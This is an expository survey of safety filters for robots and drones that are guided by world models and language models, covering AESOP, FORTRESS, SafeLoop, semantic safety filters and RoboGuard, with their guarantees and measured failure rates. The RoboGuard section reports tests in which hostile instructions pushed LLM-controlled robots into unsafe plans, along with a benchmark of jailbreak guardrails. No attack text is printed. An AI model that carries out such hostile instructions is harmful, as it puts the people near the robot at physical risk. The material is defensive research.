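*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that a filter can miss a danger even when its world model has no measured prediction error. The paper constructs a system with two quantities, of which the encoder keeps only the first. The first stays constant while the second grows exponentially, making the system increasingly dangerous. A rough everyday counterpart is a pan heating on a stove, with an encoder that records the pan's position but nothing about its temperature. The world model predicts the position perfectly, so its measured error is zero, and the filter reports "safe" throughout. If the hidden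 quantity starts at 1% of the dangerous level and doubles every second, it reaches that level in under seven seconds.

No monitor that works from the latent and the commands can detect this, because a safe run and a dangerous one look identical to it. The impossibility depends on three conditions together: the missing quantity leaves no trace in the latent, it grows by itself, and the harm has no upper limit. If the missing quantity dies away instead, a guarantee can carry over with a safety margin:

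true safety ≥ latent safety value − D

D is the largest difference in true safety between states that the encoder cannot tell apart. Errors in the world model's predictions require a further margin. The example shows that a world model can predict well without being a sound basis for safety. It is artificial, though, and does not prove that any existing robot has such a blind spot.

Prediction errors that can be detected are easier to deal with. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how world models can make false predictions outside their training data and overestimate safety. Its method, UNISafe, compares the predictions of several networks and treats a situation as unsafe when they disagree. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports a case where this fails. In simulation, a slippery patch made a car move 1.5 times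 as fast as in training. The networks' predictions agreed but were all wrong, and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted latent, then uses the lowest value it can find within that radius, so it becomes more cautious when predictions have been poor. They tested it on an arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, replaying recorded movements in 480 runs across four filters. When the camera images were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

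The extra search slows each check to an average of 39.6 milliseconds, compared with 18.1 for the filter of Nakamura and colleagues. Both fit within the arm's 67-millisecond control step, but the slower one would take too long for a robot running at 50 Hz, which has a 20-millisecond step.

Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings of the tomato tests, the limit is about 56% of the steps in a ten-second run, and it holds with 75% probability. They state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. The method also could not detect the heating pan, where the prediction error is zero.

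### What calibration adds

Conformal calibration gives a learned filter a measured error rate instead of a proof. The filter scores every proposed action for danger and refuses those at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers collect hazardous actions not used in training and sort them by score. With 598 such actions, setting the threshold at the 11th lowest score lets ten of them through. A new hazardous action from the same source then has at most a 2% chance of being accepted. This limit holds even for a poor filter, though a poor filter refuses more safe actions.

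Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, published in November, used these numbers for a simulated ball that has to roll through a maze. The ball's position and speed come from its own sensors, but a block placed somewhere in the maze appears only in the camera images. They compared three sources for the filter's latent:

| Source of the latent | Hazards accepted | Hazards from the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
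|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three meet the 2% target within statistical error. But the first filter accepts almost one in six of the hazards that the block causes, because its encoder had dropped the block even though it was in the images. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter never gave the right answer for both scenes. Its average still looks good because most hazards involve the walls, which the filter can infer from the ball's position.

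A robot's owner would want to know the rate for each kind of hazard, especially the rare ones. Engineers can calibrate separately for each kind, but they have to think of it first and collect enough examples, at least 49 for a 2% target. If a filter cannot detect the block, a stricter threshold would also make it refuse a large share of harmless actions.

Changing what the encoder keeps worked much better. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The share of runs ending in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share ending in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%. This fits the earlier proof that the problem lies in the encoder. The experiment covers one maze and one world model, and the encoder needed labelled examples of the hazard it was supposed to detect.

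The 2% also applies to each hazardous action separately. If a planner proposes 35 of them and the chances are independent, the filter has about an even chance of accepting at least one. The figure holds only for hazards like those in the calibration data, which in the maze came from random movements. A planner pursuing a goal may run into different hazards, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to such a planner's actions for future work.

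## How AESOP keeps a drone's escape routes open while a language model thinks

A wheeled robot can stand still for the three seconds it takes to add a spoken zone to its filter, but a drone approaching a landing pad usually keeps flying while it waits for an answer, and each metre may put another landing site out of reach. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of accounting for that wait in the flight plan. In its system, AESOP, a small model checks every scene for anything unusual. If it detects something, a large language model decides whether the drone should carry on or divert. Until the large model answers, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every available landing site.

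### Comparing each scene with past flights

An object detector turns the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "a drone on the ground". MPNet, a language model with 110 million parameters, converts the list into an embedding, a vector of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Before the flight, engineers store embeddings e₁ to e_N from scenes in which the robot worked reliably. A new scene with embedding e gets this anomaly score:

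s(e) = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A scene therefore scores low if it closely resembles even one stored scene. To set the alarm threshold, engineers score each stored scene against all the others and pick a value that, say, 95% of the scores do not exceed. If the threshold is −0.9, a scene whose nearest match has a similarity of 0.8 scores −0.8 and raises an alarm.

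With this setting, about 5% of ordinary scenes also trigger an alarm. At ten checks a second, that would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average if the errors were independent. But successive images are nearly identical, so the false alarms would probably come in clusters.

Sinha and colleagues tested the detector on written scenarios for an air taxi. Some of the distinctions were subtle. For example, a single bird was normal but a swarming flock was not. MPNet classified 93% of the scenarios correctly, while GPT-4 got 86% right when it reasoned in writing first and 75% when it answered at once. The comparison favours MPNet because it could use the stored scenes, while GPT-4 had only a description of the task.

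### One plan with several endings

Engineers also define recovery areas, in which the drone can stay indefinitely, such as an open field where it can land. They can mark these by hand or find them with reachability analysis. At every control step, the planner computes a nominal plan towards the goal and a recovery plan for each area it is keeping available. All plans cover the next T steps and must meet these conditions:

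- Each plan starts from the drone's current state and respects its physics, speed limits and obstacles.
- Each recovery plan ends inside its own recovery area.
- The nominal plan and all the recovery plans begin with the same command.
- The recovery plans stay identical for K steps, the longest time the language model may take.

With uⁱ(t) as the command that recovery plan i gives at step t, and u⁰ as the nominal plan, the last two conditions are:

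u⁰(t) = uⁱ(t) for every i

uⁱ(t + k) = uʲ(t + k) for every i and j, and every k up to K

The length of each shared stretch matches the response time of one of the two models. The detector responds within one control step, so the drone carries out only one command before an alarm can redirect it. The slower model takes up to K steps to choose a recovery area, and until it does, the drone has to fly a path that keeps every recovery area within reach. In practice, the drone usually slows down during this time.

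The longer the language model takes to answer, the closer together the areas must be for the drone to keep them all available. In one set of simulated flights, each plan covered 4 seconds, the model had 1.5 seconds to answer, and the drone could fly at up to 1.5 m/s along each axis. That leaves 2.5 seconds after the answer, enough to fly 3.75 m along one axis, ignoring the time needed to speed up and descend. Two areas more than 7.5 m apart along that axis could not both stay available. If the model needed 3.1 seconds, the maximum separation would shrink to 2.7 m. A longer plan would allow areas to be farther apart but take more computing.

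The theorem guarantees that once a valid plan exists, the drone never breaks its limits and can always reach at least one recovery area. If the language model chooses an area within K steps, the drone arrives there at most T + 1 steps after the alarm and can stay.

The proof reuses the previous plan. After one step, the rest of that plan is still valid, and the planner can extend it by one step because the drone can remain in the recovery area. During the wait, K and T decrease together, so the shared path ends when the answer is due. Black-Box Simplex similarly relies on a stored plan, but it keeps only one.

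### A drone finds its landing pad occupied

The hardware test used a small quadrotor that had to land on a red box. It could divert to a blue box or hover in a holding zone. A bicycle tyre, a football and a drill lay on the floor, as they had during the normal flights.

In one flight, another drone was standing on the red box. The stored scenes included drones on the ground but none on the box, so the detector raised an alarm. The quadrotor pulled back from the red box along the shared path while GPT-3.5 Turbo, running in a data centre, received a description of the scene and the two alternatives, the blue box and the holding zone. The model chose the blue box, and the quadrotor landed there. When drones occupied both boxes, the model chose the holding zone. The quadrotor pulled back the same way both times because the two recovery plans were identical until the answer arrived.

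In another flight, the unfamiliar object was a keyboard on the floor. The quadrotor slowed down, the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the flight continued to the red box.

The drone jumped upwards just before it landed on the blue box, because the planner's model left out the cushion of air near a surface and the position tracking had a blind spot there. The theorem assumes an exact model of motion, so it does not cover such disturbances.

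For a larger comparison, Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment:

| Planning method | Flights that reached the chosen recovery area |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the language model answers | 15% |
| Keeps recovery plans ready but ignores the model's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The planner in the middle row always had escape routes, but it kept flying towards its goal while it waited for the language model's answer. The available routes had changed by the time the answer came, and the drone often crash-landed on its way to a recovery area it could no longer reach. AESOP's 100% follows from the theorem, since the simulation satisfied the theorem's assumptions. The size of its lead depends on where the recovery areas were and how fast the drone flew.

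### How long the answer takes

The simulation's 1.5-second figure came from another group's measurements of conversational queries to GPT-4. For the drone's own queries, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 averaged 18.9, since both wrote out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4's answer would have arrived almost 15 seconds after the end of a four-second plan.

For the physical drone, Sinha and colleagues therefore allowed the language model 4.3 seconds to answer, extended the plan to 10 seconds and limited the speed to 1 m/s. They chose 4.3 seconds because 95% of 500 test queries were answered within that time. No answer came late during the flights, but at the test rate one in twenty would, and the theorem applies only if every answer arrives within the limit.

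Difficult questions may also take longer than the test queries did. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) examines systems in which a quick model answers easy questions and passes the rest to a slower reasoning model. The reasoning model took longer on average because it no longer received the easy questions. AESOP's detector similarly forwards only unusual scenes, so engineers should measure the delay on those too.

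AESOP has no rule for what to do if the language model never answers, and its developers call this an open problem. A simple remedy would be to choose a default area in advance and commit to it when time runs out, since every area is still reachable then. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) includes such a default in its adaptation of AESOP's scheme to a small autonomous boat. If the model times out or returns an invalid answer, the boat holds its position and notifies a remote operator. Waymo's filing describes no comparable time limit for cars waiting on remote staff.

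Later timings of newer models are mixed. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed short, structured answers for a drone, while the boat's developers timed judgements of harbour scenes from an image.

| Model | Task | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Choosing a recovery area, with written reasoning | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 | The same | 18.9 s |
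| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Short structured answer | 1.6 s |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | Short structured answer | 2.4 s |
| Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on board | Short structured answer | 0.8 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Judging a harbour scene | 7.1 s |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | Judging a harbour scene | 59.2 s |

The amount of text a model writes seems to affect its response time more than the model's age does. None of the hosted models in the table would reliably respond within 1.5 seconds, and Cai and colleagues also recorded delays above 4.7 seconds. Sending a single image over their drone's field radio would add about 8 seconds.

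Small local models don't need a radio link but can be unreliable. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026) simulated drone flights with damaged navigation markers. One model answered in 0.7 seconds but followed the required format in only 1.4% of its answers. The drone completed 17% of its missions with that model and 79% with one that took 5.6 seconds. The drone slowed down during each query and could fly back to where it had taken the picture. This works over a marked course, but a hazard may have moved by the time the drone returns.

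The decision models that the LEASH safety layer uses are more promising for AESOP, since the delay they added works out at roughly 0.4 seconds or less per check. With that shorter delay, the same planner could keep more widely spaced recovery areas available or let the drone fly faster. Another option is to train a model to state its decision before its explanation. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) points out that a robot that must act quickly can then act on the decision and cut off the explanation.

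### Wrong answers and missed anomalies

The theorem brings the drone to whichever area the language model selects, even if the choice is wrong. Sinha and colleagues tested several models on air-taxi anomalies, some dangerous and some harmless:

| Model | Dangerous anomalies dismissed | Harmless anomalies treated as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 35% | 6% |
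| GPT-3.5 Turbo, written reasoning | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 2 (7B), immediate answer | 48% | 46% |

Written reasoning cut GPT-4's misses by two-thirds but caused most of the delay. The physical drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was faster but made more mistakes. Current models would probably do much better on these short texts, though judging a real scene is harder. Christensen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 40 harbour scenes, taking the majority of three answers for each. Human raters considered the chosen manoeuvre acceptable in 68% of the scenes, compared with 50% for always steering to starboard. With so few scenes, the difference could be partly chance. The models in the study often missed small cues, such as a flag warning of divers in the water.

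The language model also can't help if the detector misses an anomaly. For the physical drone, engineers set the detector's threshold to catch at least 90% of the anomalies in a calibration set. If GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of the dangerous ones, as in the air-taxi test, the two stages together would catch about 74%. This is a rough estimate from two different tests, but it is a better guide to the whole system than the 100% from the simulated flights.

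Anomalies were harder to detect in simulated driving. MPNet caught only 69% of them, even after the researchers corrected the list of objects by hand. A larger model, Mistral, caught 95% with the same corrections, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 70% on the object detector's uncorrected output, partly because that detector was trained on real photographs. Mistral also takes 320 milliseconds per scene on the drone's computer, while MPNet takes 28. At ten control steps a second, the drone would take several steps before an alarm could arrive, so the nominal plan would have to match the recovery plans for about four steps.

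A recovery area may be dangerous even if it meets the theorem's requirement that the drone can stay there. A burning roof, for example, could meet that requirement. A language model can reject the roof if the description mentions the fire, but it can choose only from the areas engineers gave it.

### FORTRESS prepares its answers in advance

A year later, an overlapping team addressed the fixed list of areas. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which queries large models before anything goes wrong.

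During normal flight, a vision-language model receives a general strategy, such as landing on an empty, flat roof, and marks suitable spots in the camera image. This takes 5.8 seconds, and the drone stores the coordinates. Another model lists ways things could go wrong, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature", in 4 to 16 seconds. FORTRESS turns each of these failure modes into an embedding φ and measures how far the description of a place x is from it:

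d(x, φ) = 1 − cosine similarity between x and φ

θ(x) = Δ − d(x, φ)

The place counts as dangerous if θ is positive. Engineers set Δ so that nearly all descriptions from past safe operation are more than Δ away. On a construction site, a four-legged robot's filter accepted a person and a ladder separately, but flagged a person standing on a ladder as a risk of worker injury.

When an alarm comes, the drone no longer needs a language model. Each danger check takes 11 milliseconds, and planning a route to a stored spot around the danger zones takes 1.28 seconds on average. If there is no safe route to that spot, the planner tries another. The danger check uses current detections, so it can still rule out a roof that people have walked onto since the drone stored it as a spot.

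Ganai and colleagues compared the embedding method with slower models that judged each scene on request. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of dangerous and safe descriptions classified correctly:

| Test | Best embedding model | Best slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Boat, written scenes | 97% | 83% |
| Car, written scenes | 90% | 86% |
| Four-legged robot on a construction site | 90% | 87% |

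A different embedding model performed best in each test. The best model for boats detected only 59% of the hazards on the construction site, so engineers need examples from their own setting before choosing one. The best model for the construction site detected 82% of the hazards there, while two slow models detected 95% and 100% but raised more false alarms. The slow models may be preferable where a missed hazard is much worse than an unnecessary detour and there is time to run them.

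In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS found and followed a safe route to a roof more than 90% of the time. A version of AESOP with the same landing spots but no danger zones planned routes close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. A third method, which kept 4 metres from every detected object, often found no route. On a physical drone, FORTRESS avoided landing on model roofs with a fire, building work or parked vehicles, and landed on a roof garden.

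The FORTRESS theorem is weaker than AESOP's in one respect. It shows that the drone will follow a route safely if the planner finds one with enough margin for steering errors, but not that a route exists or that the planner will find it in time. At 2.5 m/s, the drone covers 3.2 metres during an average planning run. AESOP's shared path could address this weakness if K covered the planner's delay instead of a language model's.

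Engineers still write the general strategies, and FORTRESS keeps the same distance from every danger, regardless of the wind. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) suggests preparing even more in advance by mapping landing risks for a whole region, because buildings and regulations change slowly. Such a map would not include temporary risks, such as a crowd in a park.

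Cai and colleagues store answers by type of object. Their onboard model decides once how much room a pedestrian needs, and the drone reuses that answer for every pedestrian. In simulated landings among moving people, this raised the success rate from 34% to 96%. When the same small model had no database of safety knowledge to consult, the success rate was 6%. In their separate city flights, the drone already had an answer for every type of object it met, so those flights did not test its response to an unfamiliar type.

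### SafeLoop returns to an earlier position

A robot arm can often escape by going back the way it came, an option that a drone planning a landing does not need to consider. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) uses this escape route to protect an arm controlled by an unmodified VLA model.

A risk predictor uses the last three camera frames, the arm's joint positions and the proposed action to estimate how likely a hazard is and how soon it will occur. It makes separate estimates for the arm, which might collide with something or get stuck, and for objects, which might be dropped or toppled, such as a cup. About once a second, a small neural network uses these estimates to choose whether to continue, save the current position as a safe waypoint, or go back. To go back, the arm follows a collision-checked path to the saved waypoint with the lowest predicted risk. The VLA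 then tries again, and may take a different path because it samples its actions partly at random.

Each method ran 384 times on simulated household tasks with the VLA model π0:

| Method | Runs with an arm hazard | Runs with an object hazard | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 20.8% | 30.2% | 59.4% |
| New action from the current position | 16.6% | 13.5% | 60.4% |
| SafeLoop | 5.2% | 6.8% | 59.6% |

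Sampling a new action without backtracking cut object hazards by more than half but did little to reduce arm hazards, and the arm often stayed wedged or in a bad position. Backtracking first accounted for most of the reduction in arm hazards. An alternative that monitors the VLA's internal signals and backtracks had slightly fewer arm hazards (4.4%) but more object hazards (9.9%).

SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% over 75 runs on physical arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with task success roughly unchanged. This result matters more than the simulated ones because the simulation did two things that are impossible on a physical robot. It ran the risk predictor in step with the robot, so a slow prediction could not arrive late, and it sometimes restored an earlier state directly when the arm could not retrace its path.

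Lou and colleagues describe a safe waypoint as one with low predicted risk, "not a formal certificate". AESOP's planner shows that the drone can reach a recovery area before relying on that area, while SafeLoop looks for a path back only after deciding to retreat. If SafeLoop finds no path, it rejects the retreat and the VLA's action goes ahead. Stopping would be a safer default for an arm fixed to a table.

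Because the system decides only once a second, a hazard can also develop between decisions. Li and colleagues describe a faster detector that can trigger a similar retreat in under 100 milliseconds. But even an early retreat restores only the arm's position. If a glass has already tipped over, the water stays on the table, and a VLA that makes the same mistake every time will make it again from the waypoint.

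## How language models write the limits before a robot moves

A robot arm needs some rules in advance because backing away cannot undo a spill. A large model may need several seconds to work out that a cup of water should not pass over a laptop, but the conclusion holds for the whole movement, so the model can write the rule before the arm moves. A fast filter can then enforce it at every control step. AEGIS does this for one obstacle. Other systems have a language model write many more kinds of limits, including where and how fast the robot may move, how far it may tilt an object, and which actions it may take.

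### From a sentence to a column of forbidden space

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a semantic safety filter for a seven-joint robot arm. Before the arm moves, software combines 50 to 200 images from a depth camera into a 3D map and labels each object. The system then gives GPT-4o a description of the scene and the names of the object in the gripper and one other object at a time. GPT-4o determines whether a spatial relation such as "above" or "around" is unsafe, whether the arm should approach with extra caution, and whether the arm may rotate the held object.

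For a cup of water near a laptop, the answers are "laptop, above", "laptop, caution" and "constrained rotation". A dry sponge may pass over the laptop freely.

To turn "above" into geometry, the software copies the laptop's points in the map and raises the copy beyond the arm's reach. It then fits smooth closed shapes around both sets of points. These shapes form a column of forbidden space rising from the laptop, so the arm has to carry the cup around it.

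Each shape comes with a function g that equals 1 on its surface and is larger outside, so h = g − 1 can serve as a control barrier function. The filter solves the same kind of program as AEGIS and permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² for an ordinary approach and a quarter of that for a cautious one. As a simplified example, suppose the column is an upright cylinder with a radius of 20 cm. At a distance of r metres from its axis, h = (r/0.2)² − 1, and the cup may approach at these speeds:

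| Distance from the column | Ordinary limit | Cautious limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 110 cm/s | 28 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 10 cm/s | 2.6 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 2.5 cm/s | 0.6 cm/s |
| At the edge | 0 | 0 |

If the cup is 10 cm from the column and the operator commands 20 cm/s towards it, the filter cuts the approach speed to 2.6 cm/s and leaves any sideways motion roughly unchanged.

The limit on tilting is weaker. Brunke and colleagues only penalize rotation, because a strict limit could leave the program without any permitted command. The arm's median rotation speed was 75% lower with the cup than with the sponge, but the filter can still tilt the cup if the other limits rule out most alternatives.

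### Missed rules and unnecessary ones

In the main tests, a person steered the arm by remote control while the filter ran 45 times a second. Each set-up had 40 runs, covering eight combinations of scene and held object. The table gives the share of time steps with at least one broken limit for three of the set-ups.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
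| Laptop and books, nothing held | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The semantic filter also scored zero in the other five. As with SafeTap, these scores show that the robot obeyed its rules, and they don't count tilting. The rules could still be wrong, so Brunke and colleagues separately compared GPT-4o's answers with the known correct answers for more than 50 constraints.

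When GPT-4o had to list every constraint at once, it found 78% of the necessary ones, and only 29% of those it listed were necessary. When it answered one question at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of those it listed were necessary. At the second set of rates, a kitchen that needs 50 constraints would get about 33 unnecessary ones and lack at most one. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until the answers were accurate enough on a validation set, so results in unfamiliar kitchens may be worse.

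This imbalance is sensible, because an unnecessary rule causes a detour, while a missing one leaves the laptop unprotected without any warning. The detours may not slow the work much. In a small study of carrying a bottle, people completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it. In a crowded kitchen, though, enough unnecessary columns could block every route.

Choosing from a library of existing rules can be harder than answering one narrow question at a time. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to pick the applicable rules from a list of 93. In 150 new combinations of task and scene, it found 37% of the rules that applied, and 40% of its choices were correct. So a second model inspects each plan, corrects the set of rules and sends the plan back if necessary. After three failed inspections,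 the robot calls a person. The best inspector judged 97.7% of plans correctly. But in a separate test of the whole system, between 20% and 50% of the final plans in each batch of ten scenes passed both the inspector and a human reviewer.

### RoboGuard turns general rules into logic

Some limits concern which actions a robot may take, so they need temporal logic instead of a shape. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, checks plans such as "go to region 1, then region 2" before the robot carries them out. Engineers give it a few general rules. In the experiments, these were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas. The system then works in three steps:

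1. A mapper on the robot maintains a list of places, the routes between them and the objects accessible from each.
2. A trusted copy of GPT-4o receives this map, the general rules and the actions the robot can perform, but not the user's instruction. It reasons in writing and produces temporal-logic rules for the present scene. If someone is standing in region 2, it might write G ¬goto(region 2), which forbids going there at any time.
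3. A program converts the rules into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it. The plan goes ahead if it satisfies the rules. Otherwise, the program substitutes behaviour that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues say the result follows the original plan as far as safety allows. Their published algorithm is cruder. It either accepts the whole plan or falls back entirely on the safety rules, so it would discard the first half of a rejected plan even if that half were harmless.

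In simulated tests with hostile instructions, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all of its safe tasks. On a physical wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every unsafe plan. In one comparison, leaving out the written reasoning raised the share of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%.

A theorem guarantees that the final plan obeys the rules GPT-4o wrote, so the remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable rules. In some experiments, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

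Ravichandran and colleagues report that RoboGuard uses one model call and about 4,330 tokens, but they don't give a time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested it on simulated household tasks and found that it added 7.6 seconds to each safe task. With RoboGuard, the tasks took 2.77 times as long overall when GPT-4o was the planner, and about 15 times as long with DeepSeek-V3.2. RoboGuard also wrongly stopped 3.34% of safe tasks when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the planner. Li and colleagues say the slow reasoning layer of such systems runs at about one cycle per second, which looks optimistic for RoboGuard.

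RoboGuard also protected less well in these tests. With the GPT-4o planner, hostile instructions led to harm in 48% of runs without RoboGuard and 24% with it. That reduction is hard to interpret because RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of runs, too few to account for a drop of 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its replanning, but the robot would presumably replan only after an intervention.

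### Filling in a template from a person's instruction

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) lets a person name the hazards, whereas semantic filters and RoboGuard rely on a model to identify them. For example, a person might tell a delivery robot to "be quiet around the bed". GPT-4o translates the instruction into a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. The bed rule might become a limit of 0.3 m/s within a metre of the bed.

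The robot's cameras then find the bed and record its shape in a 3D map. At each control step, the filter simulates 50 command sequences, then another 50 similar to the best of them. It scores each sequence by the smallest safety margin along the way. The nominal command passes if it leaves a margin above a set threshold, and otherwise the robot follows the safest sequence found. This takes 2 milliseconds on average. A smoother version, which looks for the safe command closest to the nominal one, takes 10 milliseconds. The controller has 50 milliseconds per step.

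In simulated homes and gardens, the robot obeyed the spoken rules in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of rule. With a filter that only avoided collisions, it obeyed them in 0% to 80%. With vague warnings such as "Fruits can fall from the trees", the robot never broke the rule, but it reached its goal in only 60% of runs. In the others it ran out of time, because the marked area was too large or the filter kept overriding the planner.

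GPT-4o filled in the template correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, so none of its errors went unnoticed. This is encouraging, but the 60 attempts were only twelve instructions, each repeated five times. The filter has no formal guarantee, since 50 random sequences may not include a safe one. Feng and colleagues rely on the robot's ability to stop within a few steps.

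### When the scene changes after the rule

All three systems used GPT-4o to write the specific limits, but they differ in where the rules come from and how long they last:

| System | Who writes the rule | When it expires | If the scene changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic safety filter | GPT-4o, from the scene and the held object | When the arm holds something else | The map stays as it was |
| RoboGuard | Engineers write general rules, and GPT-4o applies them | When the map changes and GPT-4o writes new rules | A newly detected person leads to a new rule |
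| From Words to Safety | A person, with GPT-4o filling in the template | No expiry described, though the list has a maximum length | The cameras keep updating the map, but the method assumes a static environment |

If someone moves the laptop half a metre along the table after the semantic filter has built its map, the forbidden column stays where the laptop was, and the arm can carry the cup over the laptop without breaking a rule. *Open-Vocabulary Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph for Robot Perception and Teleoperation Planning* (2025) describes how semantic maps in general go out of date when an object moves or disappears. Brunke and colleagues tested only static scenes and left changing ones to future work.

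In this example, the laptop's location is out of date but the rule is still correct, because water can damage a laptop anywhere. The robot needs only a fast tracker to move the column, like the one Agarwal added to AEGIS. It has to query GPT-4o again only when the arm picks up something else or a new kind of object appears.

A new object is harder to handle because no rule exists for it yet. In one of RoboGuard's physical tests, the map started empty, so the robot could explore without restrictions. Once the mapper detected a person, GPT-4o wrote a rule that kept the robot away from them. If writing the rule takes 7.6 seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 7.6 m before the rule is ready, unless it slows down or stops for any object without a rule.

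Another remedy is to renew the judgement often and keep it only while it is relevant. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026), a model rates how strongly a wheeled robot should yield to whatever is in view. The rating adjusts α in a control barrier function that runs at 60 Hz. Each rating takes 0.158 seconds on average, because the software reads it from the model's output probabilities instead of waiting for a full text answer. The robot left 40 cm more room around a person than around a harmless object in the same place.

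The software requests a new rating about 12 times a second. It keeps a rating until the encounter ends, even if the robot turns its camera away while steering around a person. A fixed time limit would be simpler, but the rating could expire while the person was still there. The robot would then stop leaving extra room, unless it switched to a stricter default, such as driving slowly until the next rating arrived.

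### When the planner and the rule writer miss the same hazard

RoboGuard used GPT-4o to write both the plan and the rules. If the model fails to identify an action as dangerous, the plan may include it and the rules may fail to forbid it. Wu and colleagues likewise use one model, GPT-5.5, to describe the scene, write the plan and review the inspector's corrections before the system learns from them.

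Language models often write dangerous plans. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models on 1,044 difficult tasks. The safest, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort, produced a workable plan for 99.5% of them, but nearly one in five of those plans was dangerous. Suppose a rule writer misses one hazard in ten. If its misses were independent of the planner's, about 2% of plans would be dangerous and not covered by a rule. If it missed half of the hazards that the planner had missed, about 10% would be.

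*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This overlap was larger for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. Having another company's model write the rules therefore helps, but probably not much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, the faster kind of judge that the LEASH safety layer uses. Adding more judges has the same weakness, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that shared errors make a consensus look more reliable than it is. These studies measured judgements of text, so the overlap for physical hazards may be larger or smaller.

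The best-supported response is to assess safety in a separate context from planning. A model that can identify a danger may still fail to account for it when planning towards a goal. In *CAPSafe* (2026), several models recognised more than 91% of unsafe actions when they judged them one at a time, yet wrote unsafe plans. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) used a separate judge to find hazards. With the judge's advice, Qwen 3 VL 32B dealt with 71.1% of hazards from misused appliances, up from 0.7%.

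This also helps to explain how one copy of GPT-4o could catch another's unsafe plans in RoboGuard's tests. The copy that wrote the rules never received the hostile instruction and had no task to complete. But separating the two roles does not give a model knowledge it lacks. In one SafetyALFRED setting, Qwen identified only 57.2% of the hazards, and the robot dealt with 32.5%.

Fixed templates reduce a different kind of error. In *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model sets the limits for a simulated car only by choosing labels from four short lists. The road surface, for instance, can be dry, wet or covered in snow. A fixed table turns the labels into values for tyre grip and visibility, which determine how hard the car may brake or steer and how closely it may follow other cars. The lists allow only 54 combinations, so engineers can check every one before the car drives.

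The car completed all its simulated trials. But the lists have no label for ice, and "dry" would be a valid answer for an icy road. The model also updates its labels only every two seconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels 40 m in that time.

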